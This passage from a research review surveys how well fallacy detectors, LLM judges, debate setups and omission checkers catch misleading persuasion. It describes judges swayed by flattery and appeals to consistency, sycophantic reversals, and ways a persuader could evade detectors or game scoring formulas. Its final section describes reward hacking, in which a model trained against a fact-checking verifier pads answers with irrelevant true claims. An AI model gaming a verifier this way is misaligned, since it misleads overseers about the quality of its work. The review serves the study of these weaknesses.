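To find out what ModernBERT's labels depended on, they also had the language model write arguments on the same topics using a different scheme. If the source was a bad appeal to authority, for example, the new argument might warn about a chain of consequences. ModernBERT labelled 85.9% of the new arguments with the fallacy that matched their new scheme and only 0.4% with the original fallacy. It had learned to recognise kinds of argument, and it labelled each kind as a fallacy whether or not the particular argument was flawed.

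Three annotators who hadn't seen the classifier's output judged 72 of the machine-written same-scheme arguments and accepted 67 as sound. ModernBERT still flagged 56.6% of the 53 accepted arguments from CoCoLoFa, which suggests that flaws in the arguments don't explain all its flags. It also flagged 7 of 13 sound same-scheme arguments written by people, though 13 is too few to give a reliable rate.

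The language models' figures are less reliable because their false-alarm rates depend partly on the prompt. When the researchers asked only whether an argument was fallacious, not which type of fallacy it contained, all three models flagged the benchmark's own sound texts more often than the constructed ones. When the prompt did ask for the type, the models still tended to pick the fallacy that matches the argument's scheme. This tendency was weaker in Sonnet 5, the most capable of the four, than in Haiku 4.5.

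ModernBERT's mistakes on fallacious arguments matter more for evasion. In 76.9% of them, it labeled the argument as not fallacious rather than choosing the wrong fallacy, so the argument got through without a flag. Another obvious way to evade a detector that responds to an argument's form is to reason badly in a form that isn't on its list.

### The cost of using many flags

An operator might hope to close such gaps by running many detectors at once, say one for each of ten fallacies. Suppose each wrongly flags 5% of sound arguments, which would be excellent by the standards above, and that their errors are independent. The share of sound arguments that get at least one flag is:

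1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

The share of sound arguments wrongly flagged falls to 5% if the detectors' errors overlap completely and rises to 50% if they never overlap. To keep that share at 5% with independent errors, each detector could wrongly flag only about 0.5% of sound arguments.

The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common fallacies are. Suppose one argument in ten is fallacious and the ten detectors together catch 90% of those. In 1,000 arguments, they would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag about 360. Four in five flags would then be mistakes, and readers would soon learn to ignore the flags.

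Requiring two detectors to flag an argument before showing a warning cuts false alarms from 40% to about 9%. But a persuader can then trip one detector in every argument without triggering a warning. Avoiding this tradeoff requires a detector that is better at telling sound arguments from fallacious ones.

### Disguised fallacies

The obvious way to test evasion is to reword fallacious arguments that a detector catches, hiding the fallacy without removing it, and count how many the detector then misses. Many studies have run this kind of test on factual claims, but very few have run it on fallacies. The closest good experiment tested people instead of software.

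In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) took 200 arguments from LOGIC covering its five most common fallacies. Four language models produced 800 emotional versions by using loaded words or adding a vivid image or personal story. Three annotators then named the fallacy in each argument or said that it had none.

People recognised about 91% of the original arguments as fallacious and 86% of the emotional ones. They found it harder to name the type of fallacy, and their macro-F1 on that task fell from 0.563 for the original arguments to about 0.48 for the emotional ones, a relative drop of 14.5%. Loaded words chosen by a Qwen model produced the lowest score, 0.380. Longer additions reduced scores less, possibly because an added sentence leaves the original argument intact and easy to find, while a changed word alters the argument itself.

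Emotional rewriting made the fallacies modestly harder to detect, but part of the five-point drop may have occurred because some rewritten arguments no longer contained the fallacy. In an earlier check of eight models, the rewriting preserved the fallacy in 89% of cases. Chen and colleagues then kept the more reliable models and techniques, but a few of the 800 versions may still have lost their fallacy. The emotional versions were also only 0.04 standard deviations more convincing on average. Most readers found these textbook arguments unconvincing in either form, so the experiment provides little evidence about fallacies good enough to fool people.

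There are only scattered examples of software misclassifying fallacies. In *ArgBench* (2026), a collection of tests of argumentation skills, Llama-3.3-70B mistook an appeal to emotion for a false dilemma, and a Mistral model classified another appeal to emotion as a fallacy of relevance. Both models still reported a fallacy, so both arguments would have been flagged.

Fallacy detectors and models that judge arguments should in principle be easier to evade than fact-checkers. An attacker who rewords a false claim has to keep it false, so evidence can still be used to refute it. An attacker who makes a bad inference can often leave the faulty premise unstated, as in the lucky necklace example, and the reader supplies it. This is a reason to expect evasion, but it doesn't show how often evasion succeeds.

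### Resisting a fallacy without being asked to name it

Unlike a fallacy detector, a model that reads an argument while answering some other question has not been told to look for fallacies, and may be misled by them. *Truth or Sophistry?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called LoFa to measure whether models are misled in this way.

LoFa has 1,952 questions with a definite answer, such as which element is most abundant in the Earth's crust. Each comes with a wrong answer and about ten arguments for it, one for each type of fallacy. The test has three steps:

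1. The model answers the question. If it is wrong, the test stops.
2. The model sees the false claim without any argument. If it accepts the claim, the test stops.
3. The model reads up to three fallacious arguments for the claim and answers the question again after each one.

The score is the share of the remaining cases in which the model still avoids the wrong answer:

resistance after k arguments = (cases in which the model hasn't adopted the wrong answer after k arguments) ÷ (cases that passed steps 1 and 2)

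Expressing uncertainty counts as resistance. The table shows percentage scores after three arguments, for all ten fallacies together and for three of them individually. A straw man is a distorted version of an opponent's view that is easier to attack.

| Model | All ten | Equivocation | Straw man | Circular reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60 | 26 | 44 | 77 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 20 | 45 | 83 |
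| Llama-3.1-405B | 77 | 29 | 57 | 93 |
| GPT-4 | 84 | 80 | 78 | 89 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89 | 87 | 85 | 93 |

Larger Llama models resisted fallacies better overall, but size made almost no difference for equivocation, where the 70B model did worse than the 8B one. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 did not have this weakness. GPT-4's weakness was the appeal to authority, though not consistently. It scored 39.2% on one of LoFa's four sets of questions and between 71% and 79% on the other three. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its resistance to most fallacies by 7 to 13 points but lowered its resistance to appeals to authority by about 2.

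All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are best read as a record of older models. The scores of DeepSeek-V3, the newest of them, suggest that a leading model of late 2026 would do well on simple questions of fact.

A bigger problem is that LoFa doesn't isolate bad reasoning. For each argument, a language model first made up plausible "facts" supporting the wrong answer, and the pipeline then used these alongside true facts to write the argument. A model that changes its answer may have accepted the fallacious reasoning, or it may have accepted the made-up facts and reasoned correctly from them. An appeal to an invented expert contains both a fallacy and a made-up fact. Step 2 removes models that accept an assertion without evidence, but it can't remove those that accept one with made-up evidence. LoFa has no control that puts the same made-up facts into an argument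 without a fallacy.

The screening also gives each model a different set of cases. Step 2 removes the cases where an easily persuaded model has the least confidence in its answers, so its final score covers only its most confident answers.

LOGICOM, an older debate experiment, found in 2024 that models often gave up their position when an opponent used fallacies. Shen and colleagues object that its topics, such as whether the school day should be longer, have no right answer, so a change of mind wasn't necessarily a mistake. LoFa fixes that, but it tests models only on questions they can already answer. A model that can already answer a question can reject an argument against its answer without finding the flaw. That may be why GPT-4 could resist fallacies 84% of the time on LoFa but name only 40% of them on LOGIC. A persuader who wants to mislead would choose questions that neither the reader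 nor the model can answer, and LoFa excludes all of those.

### Language models as judges

A language model that judges the whole argument isn't tied to a list of fallacies, but persuasive wording can sway it.

In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether persuasive remarks affect how language models grade mathematics, where wording should make no difference. They collected up to 100 problems from each of six sources and had GPT-4o write solutions containing errors. Fourteen language models graded each solution from 0 to 5, first as written and then with persuasive remarks added. The seven kinds of remark included flattery, pleas for sympathy, claims of expert approval and appeals to the model's supposed earlier verdicts.

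All fourteen judges gave some wrong solutions higher grades when persuasive remarks were added. The largest average rise was 8%, when GPT-3.5's mean grade on one set of competition problems went from 3.88 to 4.19. Appeals to consistency with earlier verdicts worked best. Among four judges analysed closely, these appeals raised the grade in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and problem set, by an average of 3.55% in those 22. Pleas for sympathy raised it in only 7. The larger Qwen2.5-72B was more easily swayed by appeals to consistency than the 14B version. Telling the judges to ignore persuasion only partly reduced the effect. Combining persuasion techniques made it larger.

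These shifts are small. A rise of 3.55% on a typical grade of 3.6 is about 0.13 points, which matters only for a text already close to the pass mark. The 3.6 itself is more worrying, because it means the judges gave wrong solutions well over half marks before anyone tried to persuade them. Some of that is fair credit for mostly correct work, but such a judge might pass a wrong solution even without persuasive tricks.

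Mathematics at least has right answers. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, chose questions that don't, taking 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges had disagreed. Four language models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments for the two sides. Twenty set-ups of other or the same models then decided the cases after reading one argument from each side. Because the researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, each advocate should win half the time if only the merits of the case matter. They measured the departure from that:

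persuadability = |wins of advocate 1 − wins of advocate 2| ÷ (2 × number of trials)

If one advocate wins 75 trials out of 100, persuadability is 50/200, or 0.25. It can't exceed 0.5.

Every judge could be persuaded to some degree. The strongest advocate (usually GPT-5.1) beat the weakest (usually GPT-4o) in 63% to 91% of trials, depending on the judge. The range was 66% to 79% when the judge was one of the large commercial models of late 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1).

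This isn't necessarily a defect. A judge should be moved by a better argument, and since the cases have no agreed answer, nobody can say whether the better advocate misled the judges. The advocates also seem to have won partly on substance. In all eight match-ups, an advocate that had seen the arguments lawyers made in the real case narrowly beat a copy of itself that hadn't.

Suttle and Lillis swapped which side came first in the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, leaving every argument unchanged. The large commercial models reversed their decision in 11% to 18% of trials, and the smaller models in 22% to 58%. GPT-5-nano on its lowest reasoning setting reversed most often. It had seemed the least persuadable judge of all, but its decisions were closer to random than firm. Before choosing a judge for its resistance to persuasive writing, an operator should check that it can tell good arguments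 from bad ones.

It is uncertain whether models can do that on difficult material. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers had scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the test includes only the 92 pairs on which they reported strong confidence. The paper estimates that a human expert would agree with the resulting labels 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, agreed with them 60% of the time.

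That is about 55 pairs out of 92, and someone tossing a coin would do at least as well about 4% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence of ability. One reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that the test was unfair to both sides, since the researchers spent roughly ten minutes on each proposal and the model used little computation and couldn't search the web. With more time and effort, both the model's choices and the researchers' labels might change.

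An automated judge of persuasive writing faces the same difficulty as in TASTE, because there is no answer key and the experts agree only about three-quarters of the time. But TASTE involves no deception, and research proposals are an unusual kind of argument.

### Whether an opponent improves the verdict

A judge might do better if someone argued the other side. Economic theory offers some support for this idea when the speakers' interests conflict, and researchers began testing it with language models before 2025.

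Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had two models argue for opposite answers to questions about a story that only the debaters could read. Language-model judges picked the right answer 76% of the time after a debate and 48% of the time without help. For human judges, the figures were 88% and 60%. Making the debaters more persuasive helped the judges find the truth. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found that judges did better after a debate than after hearing from one adviser who had to defend an answer chosen at random. Compared with a judge who answered alone, however, debate helped reliably only when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, and results on other tasks were mixed.

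Suttle and Lillis provide newer evidence. They had each judge decide a case from the facts alone, then gave it one argument by GPT-5.1 for the side it had ruled against, with no rebuttal. The table shows the percentage of decisions each judge changed, but these cases can't show whether the verdicts became more accurate. The last column gives the results when the judge also saw its earlier decision.

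| Judge | One argument | One argument and its own earlier decision |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, more reasoning | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-5.1, more reasoning | 17 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 11 | 55 |
| DeepSeek 3.1, reasoning | 74 | 46 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 93 | 69 |
| GPT-5-nano, least reasoning | 82 | 77 |

The cheaper and more open models mostly accepted whichever position was argued to them. This helps persuaders, because a platform that checks millions of posts has a strong reason to use a cheap model, and a post normally argues only one side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely changed its answer when it was given the argument at the start, but usually did when a user raised the argument as an objection to what it had already said. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, and note that it mostly disappears when two sides are present,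 because there is no longer a single opinion to agree with.

Adding an opponent therefore removes one easy way to get a favourable verdict, but it lets the persuader gain an advantage by running a stronger model than the platform uses for the opposing case. In the two-sided trials, the better advocate won more often whichever side it was on. In the 2024 debates, greater skill on both sides helped the correct answer win, but the two debaters were evenly matched and had both read the story. An opponent that has seen only the persuader's text can question its reasoning, but it can't quote evidence the persuader left out without finding it first.

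## Tests with misleading texts made of true statements

Some misleading texts contain no false sentences and state no faulty inferences. To catch one, a checker has to detect either that true facts are arranged in a misleading way or that an important fact is missing.

### What a list of atomic facts loses

Suppose a landlord cuts off the heating in Rosa's flat in January. She stops paying rent in February, and he takes her to court in March. A friend of the landlord says, "Rosa stopped paying her rent. Her landlord cut off her heating. He has taken her to court." All three sentences are true, but most people who hear them will think Rosa started the dispute.

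As with John and Marilyn's break-up, an atomic-fact scorer gives both versions full marks, here 3 out of 3. The scorer's list of facts omits their order, and so also omits the cause that listeners infer from it. Dates would expose the trick, but the friend gives none for the checker to refute.

The score doesn't reflect emphasis either. The friend could write a page about the unpaid rent and half a sentence about the heating, and every fact would still be correct. If he left out the heating altogether, the score would be 2 out of 2.

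### Reordered stories

Zheng and colleagues built MontageLie, a benchmark of misleading texts made of true statements. Each of its 1,303 items starts with a long source, either a television transcript or a literary text, and an accurate summary of it. The sources average about 4,200 words and the summaries about 260. GPT-4o mini broke each summary into a chronological list of events. A program shuffled the list, and the model then wrote a new summary one event at a time, as if each event had happened after the one before it.

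The benchmark has four levels of difficulty, which depend on how far the new order departs from the old one:

shuffle degree = (pairs of events in the wrong order) ÷ (all pairs of events)

The friend reverses one of the three pairs of events in Rosa's story, so the shuffle degree is 0.33. Easy items have a shuffle degree of 0.80 to 0.90, so their events are almost in reverse order. Medium items range from 0.55 to 0.65, hard ones from 0.30 to 0.40, and extremely hard ones from 0.05 to 0.15.

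Two annotators, one of them an author of the paper, checked 200 of the reordered summaries. At every level, they found that the meaning had changed in at least 96% of cases, the events were intact in at least 98%, and the text read smoothly in at least 94%. They did not judge whether a reader would now blame the wrong person. A random shuffle sometimes shifts the blame and sometimes only produces an odd chronology, whereas a persuader would choose the order on purpose. MontageLie is therefore a better test of sensitivity to order than of resistance to skilled deception.

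The researchers then had several evaluators score how well each summary matched its source. FActScore checks atomic facts, AlignScore checks sentences, and the language models assess the whole summary. The table gives each evaluator's AUROC for ranking accurate summaries above reordered ones, as a percentage, with 50 equivalent to guessing.

| Evaluator | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extremely hard | Average |
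|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, using GPT-4o mini | 50.9 | 51.1 | 50.2 | 49.7 | 50.5 |
| AlignScore | 56.5 | 56.9 | 56.8 | 56.3 | 56.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, whole text | 61.1 | 60.9 | 58.4 | 54.4 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, whole text | 65.8 | 65.8 | 63.1 | 59.2 | 63.5 |
| GPT-4o mini, whole text | 68.8 | 66.4 | 63.2 | 58.6 | 64.2 |
| DoveScore, using GPT-4o mini | 69.1 | 68.3 | 65.8 | 57.9 | 65.3 |

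FActScore, which splits the text most finely, did worst. It scored nearly 14 points lower than the whole-text judge listed above DoveScore in the table. Both use GPT-4o mini, so the gap almost certainly comes from the splitting. The accurate and reordered summaries contain the same events, and FActScore can't distinguish them once it has split them into separate facts. AlignScore did slightly better, probably because a whole sentence can keep two events in order.

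The judges that read the whole text at least have access to the order of events, but the best of them still scored much closer to guessing than to perfect. They were also small or dated, and nobody appears to have rerun MontageLie on the leading models of late 2026. Those models would probably do much better, since the task is to compare two timelines with both texts available. Within the Qwen3 family, the average score already rose with size, from 50.9 at 1.7 billion parameters to 63.5 at 32 billion.

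### Adding a check on order

Zheng and colleagues' own method, DoveScore, keeps the splitting but adds a check on order. It separates events from descriptions, such as the fact that octopuses have three hearts, which are true wherever they appear in a text. After checking each fact, it puts the confirmed events into the order given by the source and the order given by the summary, and compares the two:

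DoveScore = α × (share of events that are correct) × (1 − shuffle degree) + (1 − α) × (share of descriptions that are correct)

Here α is the share of all the facts that are events. The friend's version of Rosa's story contains only events, so it scores 1 × 1 × (1 − 0.33) = 0.67, while the chronological version scores 1.

DoveScore averages 65.3, more than 8 points above the best earlier method that checks a text in pieces and almost 15 above FActScore. But it is only 1 point above GPT-4o mini when that model is given the whole text. The order check mostly restores what splitting the text removes. Its practical advantage is that it could show a reader which events are out of order.

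A persuader could also exploit the formula. A text with 20 events has 190 pairs, so swapping two neighbouring events lowers the order term only to 0.995, even if the swap moves the blame from one person to another. Padding a text with true statements can raise its score. If the friend added three true descriptions of Rosa's building, his version's score would rise from 0.67 to 0.83. On the extremely hard items, where few pairs are out of order, DoveScore did slightly worse than two of the whole-text judges.

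A better check would give more weight to pairs of events whose order suggests a cause. Rebboud, Lisena and Troncy (2025) take a step in this direction in *Integrating Causal Reasoning into Automated Fact-Checking*. They extract the relations between events in a claim and in the evidence, then look for contradictions between the two chains of events. They call their results on two datasets a first baseline. Such software would still have to recognise a cause that the writer only hints at.

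### Finding the missing facts

In MontageLie, the checker has a source that contains the whole story. To find omissions in an ordinary article, a checker needs the relevant facts that the writer left out and a standard for deciding which of them matter, neither of which a claim checker needs.

Occasionally, readers can detect an omission from the text alone. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) quotes a conservative German newspaper's report that only half of the people in a poll considered the public broadcaster ARD politically balanced, while 22% thought it leaned left. Those figures add up to about 72%, so some answers are missing, perhaps including those of people who thought ARD leaned right. A more careful writer would have hidden the gap by leaving out one of the two figures.

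Language models are much better at spotting a wrong item than a missing one. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models reviewed 240 draft answer keys for word meanings. Two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, caught 71% and 86% of the wrong entries the researchers had planted, but restored only 10% and 15% of the correct entries the researchers had deleted. A version with 72 billion parameters restored 38%, partly by suggesting additions everywhere, including more than five unnecessary ones for each key that was already complete. The models date from 2024, and the task is far simpler than reading an article.

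One alternative is to work from the source. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, change one fact in the source and leave the summary alone. For example, they replace the statement that nearly three quarters of primary schools performed well with one that says nearly two thirds did. They then measure how much less likely a language model finds the summary:

dependence = (average log-probability of the summary, given the original source) − (the same, given the altered source)

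A summary that mentions the figure should become less likely, while the probability of one that leaves it out should hardly change. On 80 pairs of summaries, one with the fact and one without, this method reached an AUROC of 0.764 to 0.825, depending on the model, compared with 0.640 for the best method that looked for the fact in the summary. Part of the signal came from wording, however. The AUROC of a simpler version, with one replacement per fact, fell from 0.713–0.779 to 0.591–0.624 when the researchers subtracted the effect of harmless rewording. Someone also has to tell the software which fact to look for, so the method doesn't identify missing facts or determine which facts are relevant.

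Other reports of the same event can supply both. Jaradat, Zhang and Li (2024), in *On Context-aware Detection of Cherry-picking in News Reporting*, collected articles on 82 controversial events from 41 outlets with different political leanings. Their method pools the statements from all the articles on an event, picks out the important ones, and lists those missing from a given article. The best model identified important statements with an F1 of about 89%. (F1 combines precision, the share of flagged statements that are important, with recall, the share of important statements that are flagged.) But about 65% of the statements in the dataset are important, so a program that flagged every statement would score about 79%. The score also measures only how well the model judges importance, and finding out whether an article misleads anyone would take further steps. The method doesn't help when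 only the persuader has written about a subject.

The main difficulty seems to be finding the missing fact. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MisleadQA*, gave six open models true statements that didn't apply to the question, such as California's minimum wage for 2016 when the question was about 2015. The models had answered all these questions correctly without help. The true statements made them switch to the wrong answer in 29.3% of cases, and false statements supporting the same wrong answers did so in 75.4%. Adding the correct fact lowered the rates to 0.9% and 21.0%. A true statement about the wrong year doesn't contradict the right figure, so a model that sees both can easily use the right one.

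Without the correct fact, the models recognised only 62.4% of the inapplicable statements as inapplicable, even though each statement named its own year or place. When they did recognise one, they still chose the wrong answer 20.3% of the time. *TruthTrap* (Shafiei, Saffari and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness with hints that were true but misleading. Models' answers matched the hint up to 77% of the time. A language model used as a judge may therefore be misled by the omission it is supposed to catch.

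### Detecting half-truths

Most research on omission in political claims uses PolitiFact's ratings, because its human fact-checkers consider completeness as well as accuracy. Tang, Wang and Tung (2025), in *The Missing Parts*, turned about 15,000 rated claims into a dataset called PolitiFact-Hidden, with the labels *true*, *half-true* and *false*. Their detector, TRACER, gives a second opinion on a fact-checker's verdict in four steps:

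1. It separates the evidence that the claim mentions from the evidence that it leaves out.
2. It infers the conclusion that the speaker wants people to draw.
3. It lists the assumptions behind that conclusion and asks, for each, whether the conclusion would become less plausible if the assumption were false.
4. It looks for omitted evidence about the assumptions that matter, and revises the verdict if necessary.

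One claim was that utility bills were higher "under the Obama economy". They were, and HiSS labelled the claim true. TRACER inferred that the speaker wanted to blame Obama's policies. It then found that electricity prices had risen faster under Bush, and changed the verdict to half-true.

On 2,000 test claims, adding TRACER to HiSS raised the share of half-truths caught from 37.9% to 66.8%. Precision rose only slightly, from 53.7% to 55.3%. These figures imply that HiSS with TRACER labelled about 490 claims half-true, about 220 of which had a different label in the dataset.

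Some of those 220 may be arguable. In the definitions DeVerna and colleagues gave their models, PolitiFact's "half true" covers claims that are only partly accurate, while "mostly false" covers claims that contain some truth but ignore critical facts. PolitiFact-Hidden labels the first group *half-true* and the second *false*. Each label therefore mixes omission with plain inaccuracy, so a detector that found every omission would still get some labels wrong.

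TRACER also has an advantage over a deployed checker because its evidence comes from PolitiFact's articles, where a human fact-checker has already found the missing facts. RADAR, a later system described in *Debating the Unspoken* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), has to search for them in a collection of about 42,000 documents. One copy of a language model, called the Politician, builds the best case for the claim from the search results. Another, called the Scientist, looks for missing context in the same results, and a third gives the verdict.

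One test claim was that the boxer Wladimir Klitschko auctioned his Olympic medal to raise money for the children of Ukraine. He did, but in 2012, ten years before the war that readers would probably think of. A single model and a debate between an ordinary advocate and critic both rated the claim true, while RADAR rated it half-true.

With GPT-4o mini, RADAR's F1 for half-truths was 61.1 when it was given the gold evidence and 56.5 when it had to search. Without the debate, its F1 with search was 41.5. RADAR's overall accuracy with search was 77.7%, but a program that always answered "false" would score 75%, because 75% of the test claims are false. On AVeriTeC, RADAR's F1 for the label that covers conflicting evidence and cherry-picking was only 23.8, though the two systems it was compared with scored lower, at 7.3 and 19.4.

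Both detectors ran on models from 2024 or earlier. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* gives the best hint of what newer models can do. It used GPT-5.4 mini to score claims checked by PolitiFact for how misleading they were. The average score was 0.37 for claims PolitiFact rated true, 0.55 for mostly true, 0.77 for mostly false and 0.90 for false. The difference between true and mostly true matters here, because PolitiFact rates a claim mostly true when it is accurate but needs more information. The model apparently detects some of that difference, although there were only 67 true and 134 mostly true claims, and it may have memorized some of PolitiFact's verdicts.

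### Every text leaves something out

One objection to all these detectors is that every text leaves something out, so a checker that flagged every omission would flag every text. Even the accurate version of Rosa's story doesn't mention her job, the landlord's other tenants or the weather in January.

Answers that aren't meant to mislead often leave out important things too. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) presents detailed marking schemes for 1,813 everyday questions, such as how to make a dish in a photograph. The best of 14 recent models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 58.7%.

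The marking schemes are one way to set a standard of relevance. They divide the content of a good answer into essential points (60% of the score), valuable points (30%) and background (10%), and can also require steps to appear in the right order. But people and a language model have to prepare a scheme for each question in advance, which nobody can do for every article a persuader might write.

Under TRACER's more general standard, an omission matters if the missing fact would make the claim's implied conclusion much less plausible. Leaving out that the landlord cut off the heating therefore matters, but leaving out the weather doesn't, unless January was dangerously cold. An earlier definition, in *Beware of deception*, also requires the speaker to have left the fact out on purpose. Intent may belong in a definition of dishonesty, but software can't easily establish it, and readers form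 the same false belief whether or not the omission was deliberate.

The plausibility test reduces false alarms. When Tang, Wang and Tung had TRACER search for evidence on every assumption, without asking which ones mattered, its F1 for half-truths rose slightly, from 60.5 to 61.2. But it mislabelled more of the other claims, and macro-F1 across the three labels fell from 65.7 to 61.7. RADAR has a similar problem, because a critic whose job is to find missing context can nearly always find some. Its creators acknowledge that the debate sometimes pushes true claims towards half-true. In a test on 150 claims, adding a third debater cut the F1 for true claims from 46.8 to 30.0.

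### How far people agree

A standard based on implied conclusions works only if people agree on what a text implies. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What's Left Unsaid?* with news previews, the headline and picture that people see before they open an article. A language model described what a reader would conclude from the preview and from the full article. A preview counted as misleading if the two conclusions differed substantially on what the event was or meant. In about two-thirds of the misleading previews, the main problem was missing background or conditions.

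Three people reviewed the 1,000 previews in the test set. Their agreement was at least 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, well above what annotators of fallacies in political debates achieved. But the researchers had already removed every preview that two language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, labeled differently. This left the clear cases, so agreement on ordinary previews is probably lower.

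Other datasets also don't show how often people agree on which omissions mislead when they see an unfiltered set of texts. Jaradat and colleagues kept a statement only if at least three annotators had rated its importance and at least 75% of them agreed. For PolitiFact-Hidden, two people checked the implied conclusions that a language model had accepted, and confirmed between 92% and 99% of them on each of four criteria. They didn't have to choose between rival readings of a claim, where disagreement seems most likely.

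Detectors made many mistakes even on the clear cases. The table shows the percentage of misleading previews that each model caught and the percentage of other previews it wrongly flagged. Every model could read the full article. The versions marked "reasoning" work through the problem before answering.

| Model | Misleading previews caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42 | 5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning | 71 | 32 |
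| GLM-4.1V-9B, reasoning | 79 | 40 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 76 | 4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, reasoning | 76 | 19 |
| OMGuard | 88 | 16 |

OMGuard is a version of Qwen3-VL-8B that Li and colleagues trained to explain how the two impressions differ. It caught the most misleading previews, but half of the previews in the test are misleading, presumably far more than on a real news site. If one preview in ten were misleading, OMGuard would raise 144 false alarms for every 88 correct flags. The large Qwen model without reasoning would raise 36 false alarms for every 76 correct flags, so an operator might well prefer it. Reasoning made the large model no better at catching misleading previews and nearly five times as likely to flag harmless ones.

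When a text misleads by leaving out a fact, a checker can supply that fact instead of only a warning, so that readers can decide for themselves whether it matters. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) describes a detector that writes out the missing fact, while most earlier detectors only assign the omission to a category. OMGuard goes further and rewrites the headline, adding at most three words. It removed the misleading impression in 75% of cases when it had to find the problem itself, and in 95% when it received a correct explanation. The test excluded headlines that no rewrite could fix. When the model was told only that a headline was misleading, not why, the success rate dropped to 17%.

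OMGuard can do this because the full article contains the fact missing from the headline. A persuader who also writes the article can leave that fact out of both, and the checker would then have to find it elsewhere.

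## Experiments that train a model against a checker

Training a model against a checker changes the model itself, so that it writes text the checker accepts at the first attempt, whereas an oracle attacker needs many tries for every text. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses to a prompt, a second model called a *verifier* scores each one, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely.

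Training a model against a verifier makes any bad responses the verifier accepts more likely. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts the 5% of a model's false answers that include an official-sounding statistic. Those answers receive the full reward, so the model may learn to put a statistic in most of its false answers, and the verifier would then accept most of them. An error rate measured before training is therefore a poor guide to the error rate afterwards.

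### A reward for supported claims

Developers usually train models against fact-checkers to make them more accurate, but the side effects reveal what the checkers miss. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model from 2024. Their verifier was VeriScore, a relative of FActScore that extracts only the verifiable claims from a response and searches the web for support. They first had to cut the time it took to check one response from about two minutes to less than five seconds. Their reward was:

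reward = F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × B

Here T is the number of claims in the response and F is the number that the evidence supports. B is 1 if a language model prefers the response to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. λ and μ are weights. A response in the wrong format gets −1.

The first term measures precision, with 1 added to the denominator so that a response without claims doesn't cause a division by zero. The second rewards detail, because otherwise a model could score well by stating only a few safe facts. The third rewards relevance. Without it, a model could answer every question with the same accurate Wikipedia article.

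In an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes is. It answered that he is an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

Chen and colleagues trained versions of the model with different parts of the reward. The table shows averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's response to the original model's.

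| Reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

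The version with the highest precision had the lowest win rate. It had learned to add general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. Adding the relevance term largely fixed this and lowered precision by a few points, but the problem returned when the researchers gave detail more weight.

This is fairly good evidence that a second checker can close a gap left by the first. The small original model supplied the relevance reward, while GPT-4o measured the win rate, so the win rate doesn't just show that the model learned to score well with the judge used in training. But no people rated the responses, so all the figures depend on automatic evaluation.

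### Padding with true statements

The precision term alone rewards padding. A response with ten claims, five of them supported, has a precision term of 5/11, or 0.45. If the model adds 20 true statements about something else, the term rises to 25/31, or 0.81, although all five unsupported claims remain. The relevance term was worth at most 0.1 in the main version, so the padded response would score higher even if it lost that term completely.

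Amatya, Setty and colleagues tested this reward in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, an October 2026 comparison of five factuality methods. They call supported but irrelevant claims *filler*. The reward rose with the number of filler claims in a biography, whether or not it included the relevance term.

In one example, the prompt was for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer. The model output a disclaimer that it had no information about him and a general description of what garden designers do. This answer had a precision term of 0.93. When the prompt was about Rangi Te Kanawa, the model wrote mostly about the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa and scored 0.67.

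The comparison doesn't show that training increased the padding, though. Discarding irrelevant claims removed an average of 1.1 supported claims from each of the trained model's biographies and 1.4 from each of the untrained model's. On more general questions, it removed 4.4 from the trained model's answers and 4.0 from the untrained model's. Amatya and colleagues ran only about a tenth of the original training steps and adjusted just a small set of added weights. Precision on biographies rose by 1.1 points in their run, compared with about 21 in the original paper. Their results establish what raises the reward, but the different versions in the table above are better evidence of what a model does after full training.

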